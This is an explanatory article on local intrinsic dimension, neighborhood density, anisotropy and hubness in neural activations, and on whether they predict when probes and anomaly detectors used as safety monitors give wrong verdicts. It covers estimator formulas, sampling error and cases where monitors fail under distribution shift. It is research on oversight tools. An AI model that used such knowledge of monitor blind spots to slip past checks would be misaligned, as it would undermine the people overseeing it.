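# Local Geometry of Neural Representations as a Predictor of Interpretability and Monitor Reliability

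## What local geometry is and what it might predict

Local geometry is the arrangement of a neural network's internal states around one particular state: how close the neighbors lie, in how many directions they spread, and whether a few directions account for most of the spread. Tools that read these internal states, such as classifiers that detect dangerous requests to a chatbot and methods that score which words or pixels drove an output, work better on some inputs, subjects and models than on others. Researchers have proposed local geometry as a quick way to predict when such tools will work.

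### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called the input's *activation*, or representation, at that layer. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token its own list.

In the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other language models, a layer does not replace the list. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the running total as a shared channel, the *residual stream*. Attention modules, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons, which transform the information at a single token, both read from this channel and write back to it. If h(ℓ) stands for the residual stream after layer ℓ, then, leaving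 normalization steps aside,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + perceptron output.

The activation after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers added. Researchers often use the last token's activation to represent the whole text, because it can contain information from every earlier token.

A list of 4,096 numbers also gives the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Activations therefore have neighbors and distances between them, which are the basis for studying local geometry.

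### Probes, attributions and anomaly detectors

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to read off a property such as truth or harmfulness. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that produces a false statement, such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney", carries an internal sign that it is false. They gave 11 language models questions with correct and incorrect answers, recorded the activation at the last token, and fitted a logistic regression, which has one weight per coordinate and a cut-off on the weighted sum. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97.

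AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, one that ranks about 90 of every 100 random pairs correctly has 0.9, and one that ranks every pair correctly has 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so someone still has to choose the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

An *attribution* is a score for how much each input feature or internal component contributed to an output. If a model rates the review "not a good film" as negative, a sensible attribution gives "not" the highest score. Many methods compute these scores from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods' explanations barely change when researchers change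 the model's parameters.

An *anomaly detector* scores how much a new activation differs from a trusted set of activations, called the *reference set*. For example, a bank might store the activations from ten thousand ordinary customer questions. When a new message arrives, the detector measures the distance from the message's activation to the tenth-nearest stored one and raises an alarm if that distance is large.

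Any of these systems becomes a *monitor* when it checks a deployed model for unsafe inputs or behavior. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's language model. Such probes take little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway. Their main weakness was *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a tool was fitted on and the data it is later used on. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift, where the input looks different but the right label stays the same (a cartoon of a cat), from semantic shift, where the input belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on (an airplane shown to a cat-or-dog classifier).

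### Dimension, density and anisotropy

The *local intrinsic dimension* (LID) at a point describes how quickly the number of neighboring reference points grows with distance. If reference points are scattered evenly along a thread, doubling the distance within which we count neighbors doubles the count. On a sheet of paper, the count grows fourfold, and in a filled room eightfold. In general, the count grows as the distance raised to the power m, where m is the dimension, and LID is the value of m near a given point. This holds even if the thread or sheet winds through a space of thousands of coordinates. Real data do not form perfect threads and sheets, so LID is rarely a whole number.

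The intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is small compared with their number of coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions of roughly 5 to 38 in models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues note in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) that estimates of intrinsic dimension almost always differ between parts of a dataset, and *Less is More* (2025) finds this variation inside language models.

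*Neighborhood density* is how closely reference points pack around a given point. It is high around a question that thousands of users have asked in slightly different words, and probably low around a question in a rare dialect about a rare disease.

*Anisotropy* is the concentration of activations in a few directions, so that even unrelated inputs have similar vectors. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) differ completely in their last two coordinates, but the cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of similarity, is 0.9999 because the first coordinate is so much larger than the others. Real activations can also be highly concentrated. In the data behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of truth probes, activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied along fewer than 100 effective directions.

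These quantities measure different ways a point can be unusual. For example, two points can have the same local density but different local dimension. Suppose each has 64 reference points within distance 1. If the first point's neighbors lie on a two-dimensional sheet and the second's fill six dimensions, 16 of the first point's neighbors fall within distance one half, compared with only one of the second's.

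*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li et al., 2018) argues for using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) rather than density to characterize adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Its illustration compares a normal point with an adversarial one. Both have the same number of neighbors (50), the same mean distance to them (0.19) and the same value on a standard density score (0.92), but the estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

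Anisotropy also differs from LID. A cigar-shaped cloud is strongly anisotropic, but a point deep inside it has very near neighbors in every direction, so its LID is high. A thread wound into a loose ball has a LID of 1, even though it spreads evenly over all directions.

### Why a tool might depend on them

A linear probe divides the whole activation space with one flat boundary, which is a compromise across all its training data. Few examples constrain the boundary where the training data were sparse. Where the data vary in many directions, training has to determine more weights from the labels, and a poorly determined weight causes errors when new inputs vary along its direction. Low density and high LID therefore both look like warning signs of probe errors.

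Probe performance may instead depend on *class separation*, the distance between the two class means relative to the spread within each class. A probe can do well even in a high-dimensional region if the classes lie far enough apart there. Cho and colleagues found that a rule that only compares an activation's distance to the two class means, within a subspace of 2 to 8 dimensions, came within 0.02 AUROC of the trained probe. If this result is typical, class separation is what matters, and finer geometry may add little.

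Gradient-based attributions can mislead when the model's output is a curved function of its features. If the output were a weighted sum of features, each feature's contribution would be its weight times its value. A gradient treats the model as such a sum near the input. Consider an output that equals a + b but never rises above 1, at the input a = 1, b = 1. A small change in either feature leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero and the attribution gives neither feature any credit. Yet setting both features to zero drops the output from 1 to 0. LID and density are only indirectly linked to this curvature, because they describe where the data lie rather than the function the model computes.

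Dimension matters most directly for anomaly detectors, because they define "normal" by neighbors, and the number of examples needed to supply enough neighbors rises steeply with dimension. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim et al., 2018) proves a bound on the error in recovering the dense region of a class from n examples. One term of the bound shrinks as n to the power −1/(2d), where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Halving that term takes 16 times as many examples when d is 2, and about a million times as many when d is 10. The number of coordinates does not affect the rate, which helps when working with activations if their intrinsic dimension is low.

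### Three claims

Papers on this subject make three different claims, and they often slide from one to another.

The *detection claim* is that bad inputs have unusual geometry. Ma and colleagues made this claim about adversarial images, which had higher estimated LID than normal ones. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) extended it to language models in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*. They hypothesized that a truthful answer stays close to natural human text and has a low LID, while a made-up answer mixes the human prompt with the model's own distribution and has a higher LID. To test a detection claim, a researcher needs only inputs labeled bad or normal, and no other tool.

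The *forecast claim* is that geometry predicts how well a tool will work for a whole dataset, concept or model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested this claim for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Across 38 datasets and six models, a measure of class separation correlated with steering success at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Intrinsic dimension was a much worse predictor. Each dataset (or each dataset at one layer) counts as one observation here, so thousands of inputs may yield only a few dozen observations.

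Forecasts of this sort can also be made without geometry. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) predicted a probe's AUROC on a larger model from the model's size and the number of labels, and was within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Some geometric forecasts also require data that could be used to test the probe directly. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026), for example, needs labeled examples of new data to predict how a probe will do on it.

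The *verdict claim* is that geometry shows, for a single input, whether a tool's verdict on it is wrong. This claim would be the most useful for safety monitoring, because it would permit a *reliability flag*, a signal not to trust the monitor on a particular input. An early example is the trust score of Jiang and colleagues, which divides the input's distance to the nearest class the classifier did not choose by its distance to the class it did choose. If a classifier labels a prompt harmless, but the prompt lies 4 units from the harmless examples and 2 from the harmful ones, the score is 0.5, which warns that the label may be wrong. The score predicted errors better than classifiers' own confidence when the feature space had few or moderately many dimensions. It worked less well in high-dimensional spaces, which is a concern for activations because they usually have many dimensions.

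Evidence for the detection claim does not carry over to the verdict claim, because a verdict can be right on an unusual input and wrong on an ordinary one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed this with image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Doubling the brightness of test pictures lowered accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected every brightened picture would have discarded four correct verdicts for each wrong one. They then used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector of unusual inputs and counted the classifier errors it caught. Even when the unusual pictures belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because classifiers also fail on ordinary pictures. It missed more when the images were altered or attacked.

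*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) derives from first principles that the best rule for rejecting likely errors conflicts with the best rule for rejecting unusual inputs. The first uses the probability of the most likely class, and the second uses how probable the input is under normal data relative to abnormal data. If two classes form overlapping clusters, a point midway between them can be ordinary even though both labels are equally likely, while a point on the far outer edge of one cluster is unusual but its label is hardly in doubt. A flag based on unusualness would accept the first point and reject the second, which is the wrong choice in both cases for catching errors. According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022), most work on detecting unusual inputs gives its purpose as detecting classifier failures but measures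 the detection of distribution shift.

How much the two overlap depends on the size of the shift. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave image classifiers two scores with separate thresholds, one for unusual inputs and one for uncertain predictions. The score for unusual inputs helped notably when the shift was large, but only marginally when the new inputs resembled the old. Geometric detection can fail when the resemblance is close. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network represented the dogs much as it did cats, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance (distance after rescaling each direction by how much the data vary along it) scored an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5.

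A forecast does not establish the verdict claim either, though pooling datasets can make it seem to. Suppose a probe is right on 95% of inputs in one dataset and 70% in another of the same size, and every input in the second has a higher LID than any in the first. LID then correctly forecasts which dataset the probe will do better on. Suppose also that within each dataset the errors are spread evenly across low and high LID, so LID does not help identify which verdicts are wrong. If a researcher pools the two datasets and tests whether LID ranks wrong verdicts above right ones, the AUROC will still be about 0.72, and the excess over the chance level of 0.5 will come entirely from the difference between the datasets. Testing the verdict claim therefore requires comparing right and wrong verdicts within one dataset and checking the result against the probe's own confidence.

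## Estimating local intrinsic dimension from activations

To test whether local intrinsic dimension (LID) predicts anything, a researcher must estimate it at particular points from a finite set of stored activations. Dozens of estimators exist, which rest on different assumptions and can give very different dimensions for the same activations.

### From neighbor counts to a formula

Let F(r) be the probability that an activation drawn from the data lies within distance r of a point x. The local intrinsic dimension at x is

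LID(x) = limit, as r → 0, of r · F′(r) / F(r),

where F′(r) is the rate at which F grows with r. The expression compares two percentages: if LID is 3, a 1% increase in a small radius brings in about 3% more neighbors. On an m-dimensional sheet of even density, F(r) = c · r^m and F′(r) = c · m · r^(m−1), so the ratio is exactly m. The constant c, which contains the density, cancels.

LID at x depends on how the density of the data changes near x, as well as on the shape the data lie on. Suppose the data lie on a straight line and their density is proportional to the distance from x. F(r) then grows as r², so LID at x is 2, even though a line has one dimension.

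Nobody knows F for real activations. The best-known estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, replaces it with a model of how neighbors appear as the radius grows. The model assumes that density is constant near x and that neighbors appear independently, as a Poisson process. The expected number within distance r is c · r^m, where c now also includes the number of reference points. New neighbors therefore appear at the rate λ(r) = c · m · r^(m−1).

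If N neighbors lie within a radius R, at distances r₁ to r_N, the log-likelihood of those distances is the sum of log λ(r_j) minus the expected count within R:

N log c + N log m + (m − 1) Σ log r_j − c · R^m.

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = N / R^m, which simply matches the expected count to the observed one. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero and substituting this c gives

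1/m = (1/N) Σ log(R / r_j).

In practice R is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor, which leaves k − 1 neighbors inside:

estimated LID = (k − 1) / Σ log(r_k / r_j), summed over j = 1 to k − 1.

Suppose the four nearest neighbors of an activation lie at distances 2, 3, 3.5 and 4. The logarithms of 4/2, 4/3 and 4/3.5 are 0.693, 0.288 and 0.134, which add up to 1.114. Dividing the number of logarithms, 3, by this sum gives an estimated dimension of about 2.7. For a second activation with neighbors at 3.6, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, the logarithms add up to only 0.182 and the estimate is about 16.5. The fourth neighbor is at distance 4 in both cases, but the other three are closer to that distance in the second. This gives a higher estimate because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so in high dimensions the nearest neighbors are all at almost the same distance.

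### Sampling error

Four neighbors are far too few for a reliable estimate. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, note that replacing k − 1 with k − 2 in the formula removes its bias when the model holds, and that the variance is then m²/(k − 3), where m is the dimension. The standard deviation, m/√(k − 3), is therefore as large as the dimension itself at k = 4. It falls to 24% of the dimension at k = 20, 10% at k = 100, and 5% at about k = 400.

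Under the same model, four-neighbor estimates for two points in data of equal dimension would be at least as far apart as 2.7 and 16.5 about 4% of the time. With 50 neighbors the error is about 15%, so the gap between 1.53 and 4.36 in the illustration by Ma and colleagues is too large to be sampling error. With 20 neighbors, however, a monitor could not distinguish a prompt in a 10-dimensional region from one in a 12-dimensional region.

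Published formulas also differ in the divisor. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) gives a version with k instead of k − 1. The first activation above then has an estimated LID of 3.6, compared with 2.7 using k − 1 and 1.8 using k − 2. The choice hardly matters at k = 100, but at small k it can explain why two papers report different estimates.

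Combining local estimates into one figure for a dataset requires choosing a type of average. When the number of neighbors, k, is small, occasional very large estimates pull the ordinary average upward. Binnie and colleagues found that the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the estimates and then inverts the result, was much more accurate for the Levina–Bickel estimator at small k.

### Other estimators

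*TwoNN* estimates the intrinsic dimension m using only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its first and second nearest neighbors. If density is constant out to the second neighbor, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a value t with probability t^(−m). In one dimension, half of all points have a second neighbor more than twice as far away as the first, but in ten dimensions only about one in a thousand do. A single ratio varies too much to give a useful estimate for one point, so TwoNN fits m to the ratios from all the points and yields one value per dataset.

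*GRIDE* does the same with more distant neighbors, such as the tenth and the twentieth. Noise affects these larger distances less, but density must stay constant over a wider area. GRIDE also gives one value per dataset.

The *method of moments* estimates dimension from an average distance. If points fill an m-dimensional ball of radius R evenly, their mean distance from the center is R · m/(m + 1), so m equals the mean distance divided by the difference between R and the mean. For the two activations above, this gives 2.4 and 16.1, close to the Levina–Bickel values. Like Levina and Bickel's method, it assumes even density. It gives one estimate per point, whereas the IDEA estimator applies the same relation to distances pooled over a dataset.

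*TLE* (tight localities estimator) is meant for small neighborhoods. It estimates LID at each point using the distances between neighbors as well as their distances to the point. With 20 neighbors, this adds 190 distances to the original 20. TLE corrects the added distances because the neighborhood boundary cuts off part of the surroundings of neighbors near the edge. It assumes that LID is nearly the same throughout the neighborhood.

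*Expected simplex skewness* (ESS) estimates dimension from angles. Its simplest version forms a triangle from the center of a neighborhood and two of its points, then divides the triangle's area by the area it would have if the two sides meeting at the center were perpendicular. This ratio is the sine of the angle at the center. Random directions become closer to perpendicular as dimension rises, so the average sine rises from 0.64 in two dimensions to 0.79 in three and 0.95 in ten. The estimate is the dimension whose expected sine matches the average in the data. ESS assumes that points fill a ball evenly, and it gives one estimate per point.

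*Local PCA* fits a flat sheet to the neighborhood of each point. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the neighbors vary and the variance along each. The estimate is the number of directions with substantial variance, often defined as more than 5% of the largest variance. The method assumes that the neighborhood is nearly flat. The estimate at each point is a whole number and cannot exceed k, because k neighbors span at most k directions from the point.

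Only estimators that give a value for each point can be used to assess a single input. TwoNN and GRIDE suit predictions about a whole dataset or layer.

### Choices that change the estimate

Estimating local dimension starts with choosing a layer. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, found that estimated dimension rose and then fell across the layers of four image-recognition networks. The rise may reflect the way layers stretch distances rather than a real increase in dimension, because a result by Schulte and Rügamer, which they cite, shows that a network's layers cannot raise certain kinds of dimension. The last token of a language model is a partial exception, because its activation takes in information from earlier tokens, so its dimension can really rise.

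Most studies use the last token's activation or average activations over all tokens. If some prompts end in a question mark and others in a noun, a prompt's nearest neighbors may share its final token rather than its subject. Ending every prompt the same way avoids this.

The reference set matters even more, because it can reverse a finding. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi et al., 2025) measured dimension among the tokens of a single prompt and found that shuffling the tokens raised it. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo et al., 2024) measured dimension across many texts, using the last-token activation from each, and found that shuffling lowered it.

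The two results concern different sets of points, so both can be right. A likely explanation is that the tokens of a coherent prompt share a context that makes their activations correlated, and shuffling weakens the correlation. Across texts, the last token's activation can reflect what each text is about. Coherent texts differ in many ways, but a model can extract much less from shuffled ones, so their activations vary in fewer directions. A claim such as "disordered input has higher dimension" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reference set. The same caution applies to proposals to detect false answers or harmful prompts by their LID.

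Near-copies in the reference set can also make an estimate much too low. If the closest neighbor of the second activation above were at a distance of 0.01 instead of 3.6, its estimated LID would fall from 16.5 to 0.5. Logs of user prompts contain many near-copies, so they need deduplicating first. An activation in the reference set must not count as its own neighbor, because a distance of zero makes the logarithm infinite.

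The fourth choice is how to measure distance. The Levina–Bickel formula depends only on ratios of distances, so doubling every distance doesn't change the estimate. Rescaling some coordinates more than others can change which points are neighbors, which matters when a few directions dominate the distances. Cosine distance, defined as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, equals half the squared Euclidean distance between the vectors after scaling both to length 1. Squaring the distances doubles the logarithm of every ratio, so cosine distances give exactly half the dimension estimate that Euclidean distances between the scaled vectors give.

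Increasing the number of neighbors, k, reduces sampling error but draws neighbors from a wider area, where density is less even and the data may curve. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux varied k from 5 to 750 on 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere. As k grew, the Levina–Bickel and TLE estimates fell, while the local PCA estimates rose. All of them were fairly stable between 20 and 50, and the survey recommends looking for such a stable range in each dataset. A stable estimate can still be inaccurate, but one that changes with every k is hard to interpret.

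The last choice, sample size, determines how local a neighborhood is. In m dimensions, halving the distance to the k-th neighbor takes 2^m times as many reference points, so more data does little to shrink high-dimensional neighborhoods. Estimates still change as the sample grows. On a 20-dimensional sphere, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux obtained a Levina–Bickel estimate of 13.5 from 500 points and 15.1 from 2,000. Comparing 500 harmful prompts with 2,000 harmless ones could therefore show a difference in dimension caused only by the sample sizes. Drawing equal numbers from both groups avoids this.

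### Tests on shapes of known dimension

No one knows the true dimension of a language model's activations, so researchers test estimators on artificial data whose dimension they know. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux drew points from 18 shapes, 100 times each, under several conditions. The table gives their average estimates for two spheres of radius 1 with 2,000 points. "Uneven" means that some regions of the sphere had many more points than others. "Noisy" means that they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate. The table also includes *DANCo*, which simulates balls of every candidate dimension and picks the dimension whose neighbor distances and angles best match the data, and *CA-PCA*, which is local PCA with a correction for curvature.

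| Estimator | 5-dim. even | 5-dim. uneven | 5-dim. noisy | 20-dim. even | 20-dim. uneven | 20-dim. noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levina–Bickel | 4.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| TLE | 5.2 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 15.1 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| TwoNN | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 16.7 | 6.4 | 22.7 |
| Local PCA | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 19.7 | 6.4 | 26.2 |
| CA-PCA | 5.0 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 11.4 | 35.4 |
| DANCo | 6.5 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 6.9 | 36.5 |

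Almost any estimator works well on clean, evenly sampled data in five dimensions. In twenty dimensions, distance-based estimators underestimate the dimension by three to five. Uneven sampling causes much larger errors. It lowered most estimates for the 20-dimensional sphere to between 5 and 7, close to the estimates for the 5-dimensional sphere. Real prompts are surely unevenly distributed too, so a measured dimension of 6 does not rule out a true dimension of 20.

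Noise instead raises estimates, because it spreads points in every direction. At distances smaller than the scale of the noise, the neighborhood has as many dimensions as the space has coordinates. More data can increase this error by bringing the nearest neighbors within that scale. On the noisy five-dimensional sphere, TwoNN's estimate rose from 7.0 with 500 points to 7.8 with 2,000. The noisy estimates of 19.0 and 18.0 for the 20-dimensional sphere are close to the true value only because the upward error from noise offset most of the usual underestimate.

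Curvature distorts local PCA estimates the most. For a three-dimensional surface that bends through six coordinates, the average local PCA estimate was 5.8 with 500 points and 3.1 with 2,000, while the Levina–Bickel estimates were 3.4 and 3.2. Binnie and colleagues saw a similar contrast on a torus, the surface of a ring. With larger neighborhoods, local PCA gave three dimensions instead of two, first on the inner side of the ring and then elsewhere, while the Levina–Bickel estimates became more accurate. Local PCA fits a flat sheet to a curved one, whereas the Levina–Bickel formula uses only distances from one point, which curvature changes less.

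Binnie and colleagues also tested how much an estimator's success depends on tuning its settings to each dataset. With 5,000 points and the best settings for each case, local PCA gave the correct dimensions for two curved datasets, 6 and 12. With one setting chosen to work well across all the datasets, it gave 11 and 23. Much of the problem comes from the rule for deciding which directions count toward the dimension. On the 6-dimensional dataset, eight published rules gave average estimates from 5.3 to 11.1, and on a flat 20-dimensional dataset they gave estimates from 1 to 20. Binnie and colleagues conclude that overfitting is frequent and that many estimators may not generalize beyond the datasets used to test them.

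The true local intrinsic dimension of activations is unknown, so researchers cannot tune an estimator's settings to match it. They could instead choose the settings whose estimates best separate a probe's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. This is legitimate, but the result needs confirmation on new data, and the estimate may be a useful score without being an accurate dimension.

Binnie and colleagues found no estimator satisfactory on curved or uneven data above six dimensions. This is a serious limitation because *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reported intrinsic dimensions of 5 to 38 for activations. ESS performed well on Binnie and colleagues' other criteria, including high-dimensional flat data, small samples and stability between samples, and they recommend it as a standard comparison.

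Estimators that work well on artificial shapes do not always work well on real data. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested the estimators on 784-pixel images of the handwritten digit 1, whose intrinsic dimension researchers believe is between 8 and 11. The Levina–Bickel estimate was 9.0 and the TwoNN estimate was 13.0. CA-PCA, one of the best performers on artificial data, gave 84.7, probably because many small variances across hundreds of pixels added up. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so their dimension could be overestimated in the same way.

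### Newer estimators

Several proposals try to fix these weaknesses. *Manifold Dimension Estimation via Local Graph Structure* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) uses regression to model curvature. On a curved surface, the coordinates along the surface determine how far it bends away from its flat approximation. The method ranks the directions in a neighborhood by variance and looks for the smallest number of leading directions that predict the next one through a quadratic formula. It did best on strongly curved shapes and struggled on flat ones, where there is no bend to predict. It also needs large neighborhoods. A quadratic formula in 38 variables has 780 coefficients, so fitting one takes at least 780 points around every activation.

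Huang and colleagues improved DANCo in 2026. The original compares the distance to the nearest neighbor with the distance to a farther one, but noise easily distorts the nearest-neighbor distance. They replaced this comparison with GRIDE's ratio of the distances to two farther neighbors. On 24 artificial shapes, with noise equal to 40% of the typical spacing between neighbors, the mean error fell from 27.7% to 17.6%.

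A second change to DANCo addresses vectors of unequal length, which are common among unnormalized activations. The modified version ignores differences in the average angle between neighbors and compares only how tightly the angles cluster. Huang and colleagues generated 70-dimensional data in 100 coordinates and scaled the points by different amounts. The original DANCo estimated 22.8 dimensions, and the modified version estimated 66.7. Dividing out the known scaling factors raised the original's estimate to 71.9, which confirmed that the unequal lengths had caused the error.

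In the four image networks, the two versions differed by 100 to 214 dimensions at the layers where the second version peaked. The true values are unknown, so it is unclear which version is more accurate. But the gap shows that the treatment of vector length can change the estimate by more than the differences between layers or inputs that a researcher might be looking for.

### Token embeddings and the meaning of an estimate

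Most of these estimators assume that the data lie on or near a *manifold*, a smooth surface that looks flat up close and has the same dimension everywhere. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption on token embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent tokens before its first layer.

Robinson and colleagues count how many tokens lie within each distance of a chosen token and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance. The slope of this curve is the dimension. The slope should be constant around a point on a manifold that does not bend too sharply. They reject the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes by more than chance would explain, at a significance level of 0.001.

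They also tested a weaker assumption, that the embeddings form a *fiber bundle*. An example is a long piece of spaghetti, which looks three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness and one-dimensional at larger ones. In a fiber bundle, the slope can fall but not rise as distance grows, so a significant rise is evidence against the assumption. They ran two separate tests for such a rise, one at small distances and one at large distances.

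The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at some tokens in all four models (GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B), and the fiber bundle hypothesis at some tokens in all but Pythia6.9B. The distribution of local dimensions in GPT2 had at least three peaks. GPT2's irregular tokens can appear only at the beginning of a word, while nearly all of Pythia6.9B's are word fragments or short strings with little meaning of their own. Llemma7B and Mistral7B have identical sets of tokens but quite different irregularities, which suggests that the irregularities come from training.

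A rejection at a token may mean that the embeddings have a sharp point or a pinch there, or that they form a smooth surface that bends more tightly than the test allows. Passing does not show that the surface is smooth. GPT2's token "#", for example, passed all three tests with an estimated dimension of about 53, but there could still be an irregularity there that the tests missed.

The experiment also covers only embeddings, not the activations of later layers, which depend on context. Robinson and colleagues prove that, for almost any choice of a transformer's parameters (a "generic" transformer), irregularities can persist into the output if the embeddings' dimension is low enough and the output is long enough. They predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable responses. The proof allows for this effect, but only measurements of real responses could show how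 large it is.

If activations do not lie on a manifold, they have no single true dimension to estimate. Even on a manifold, the dimension is a property of the distribution behind the data. Binnie and colleagues point out that a sufficiently winding curve can pass through any finite set of points, so the points alone could always count as one-dimensional. For a finite vocabulary, even the limit in the definition of LID carries no information, because once the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, there are no other tokens to count.

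An estimate can still describe how fast the number of neighbors grows over a particular range of distances, roughly from the nearest neighbor to the k-th. This growth rate is a real property of the activations and may well predict where a probe fails. But it depends on the range, so two LID values are comparable only if they were computed with the same layer, token position, reference set, distance function, k and sample size.

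## Measuring density and anisotropy

Neighborhood density and anisotropy are simpler to compute than local intrinsic dimension (LID), but each has several definitions. Two reasonable definitions of the same property can rank the same activations in opposite orders.

### Density from neighbor distances

The simplest measure of density is r, the distance from an activation to its k-th nearest neighbor in the reference set. Many anomaly detectors use r directly as their score.

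Turning the distance into a density takes one more step. If k of the N reference points lie within distance r, the ball of that radius holds a share k/N of the data. In m dimensions the ball's volume is V · r^m, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (2 for a line, 3.14 for a disk, 4.19 for a solid ball). Dividing the share by the volume gives

density ≈ k / (N · V · r^m).

The right m is the local intrinsic dimension, and the density estimate depends heavily on it. If one activation's k-th neighbor is twice as far away as another's, its estimated density is 4 times lower when m is 2 and about a million times lower when m is 20. Using the number of coordinates for m makes the estimate far too sensitive to distance. With 4,096 coordinates, a distance 1% longer would lower the estimate by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁷.

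Densities cannot be compared between activations with different local dimensions, because their units differ. Suppose k/N is 0.01 and r is 0.5 for two activations, one on a line and the other in a three-dimensional region. The formula gives 0.010 per unit of length for the first and 0.019 per unit of volume for the second, so the second looks denser. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 does not alter the arrangement of the points, but it changes the densities to 0.001 and 0.00002, so the first now looks about 50 times denser. Rescaling does not change how activations rank by the distance r, so r is the safer score when dimension varies.

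### The local outlier factor

A single distance threshold works badly when some kinds of normal input are much more common than others. The *local outlier factor* (LOF), which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares each point's density with that of its own neighbors. It takes three steps:

1. The reachability distance from x to a neighbor y is the distance between them, or y's own k-th-neighbor distance if that is larger. This floor stops near-copies from producing enormous densities.
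2. The local reachability density of x is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from x to its k neighbors.
3. LOF(x) is the average density of x's neighbors divided by the density of x.

Suppose a bank's reference set has many billing questions, whose activations lie about 0.1 from their neighbors, and a few legal questions, whose activations lie about 1 apart. An unusual message lands 0.5 from its nearest neighbors, all of them billing questions. Its k-th-neighbor distance is half that of a typical legal question, so by that measure it looks more ordinary. But its density is 1/0.5 = 2 and its neighbors' density is 1/0.1 = 10, so its local outlier factor (LOF) is 5, compared with about 1 for a typical legal question.

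LOF measures density as the reciprocal of a distance, without raising that distance to the power of the dimension m. This avoids having to estimate m, but the same score means different things in different dimensions. If the density around a point is 100 times lower than around its neighbors, its LOF is about 10 in two dimensions but only about 1.26 in twenty, so an alarm set at 1.5 would miss it in twenty dimensions.

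### Hubs

Activation A can be one of B's ten nearest neighbors without B being one of A's. If we list the k nearest neighbors of every activation in a set, each activation appears on k lists on average. In low dimensions most activations appear on about k lists, but in high dimensions a few, called *hubs*, appear on far more, and many others appear on none. In 2010, Miloš Radovanović and colleagues traced this tendency, called *hubness*, to high dimensionality itself.

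An artificial example shows the cause. If 100 points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with one more at its center, each point on the circle is 0.06 from the next and 1 from the center, so the center is not the nearest neighbor of any of them. If 10,000 points are instead scattered at random over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, again with one more at the center, the directions from the center to any two of them are nearly perpendicular. Those two points are therefore about 1.4 apart but still 1 from the center, which makes the center the nearest neighbor of all 10,000.

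Real data rarely have a point at the exact center, but a milder version of the effect remains. An activation slightly closer to the center than the rest is, on average, slightly closer to the other activations, and when all distances are nearly equal, this small difference determines which activations are neighbors. The effect depends on intrinsic dimension, so activations with an intrinsic dimension of 5 should have few strong hubs, while those with a dimension near 38, the top of the range measured in language models, could have many.

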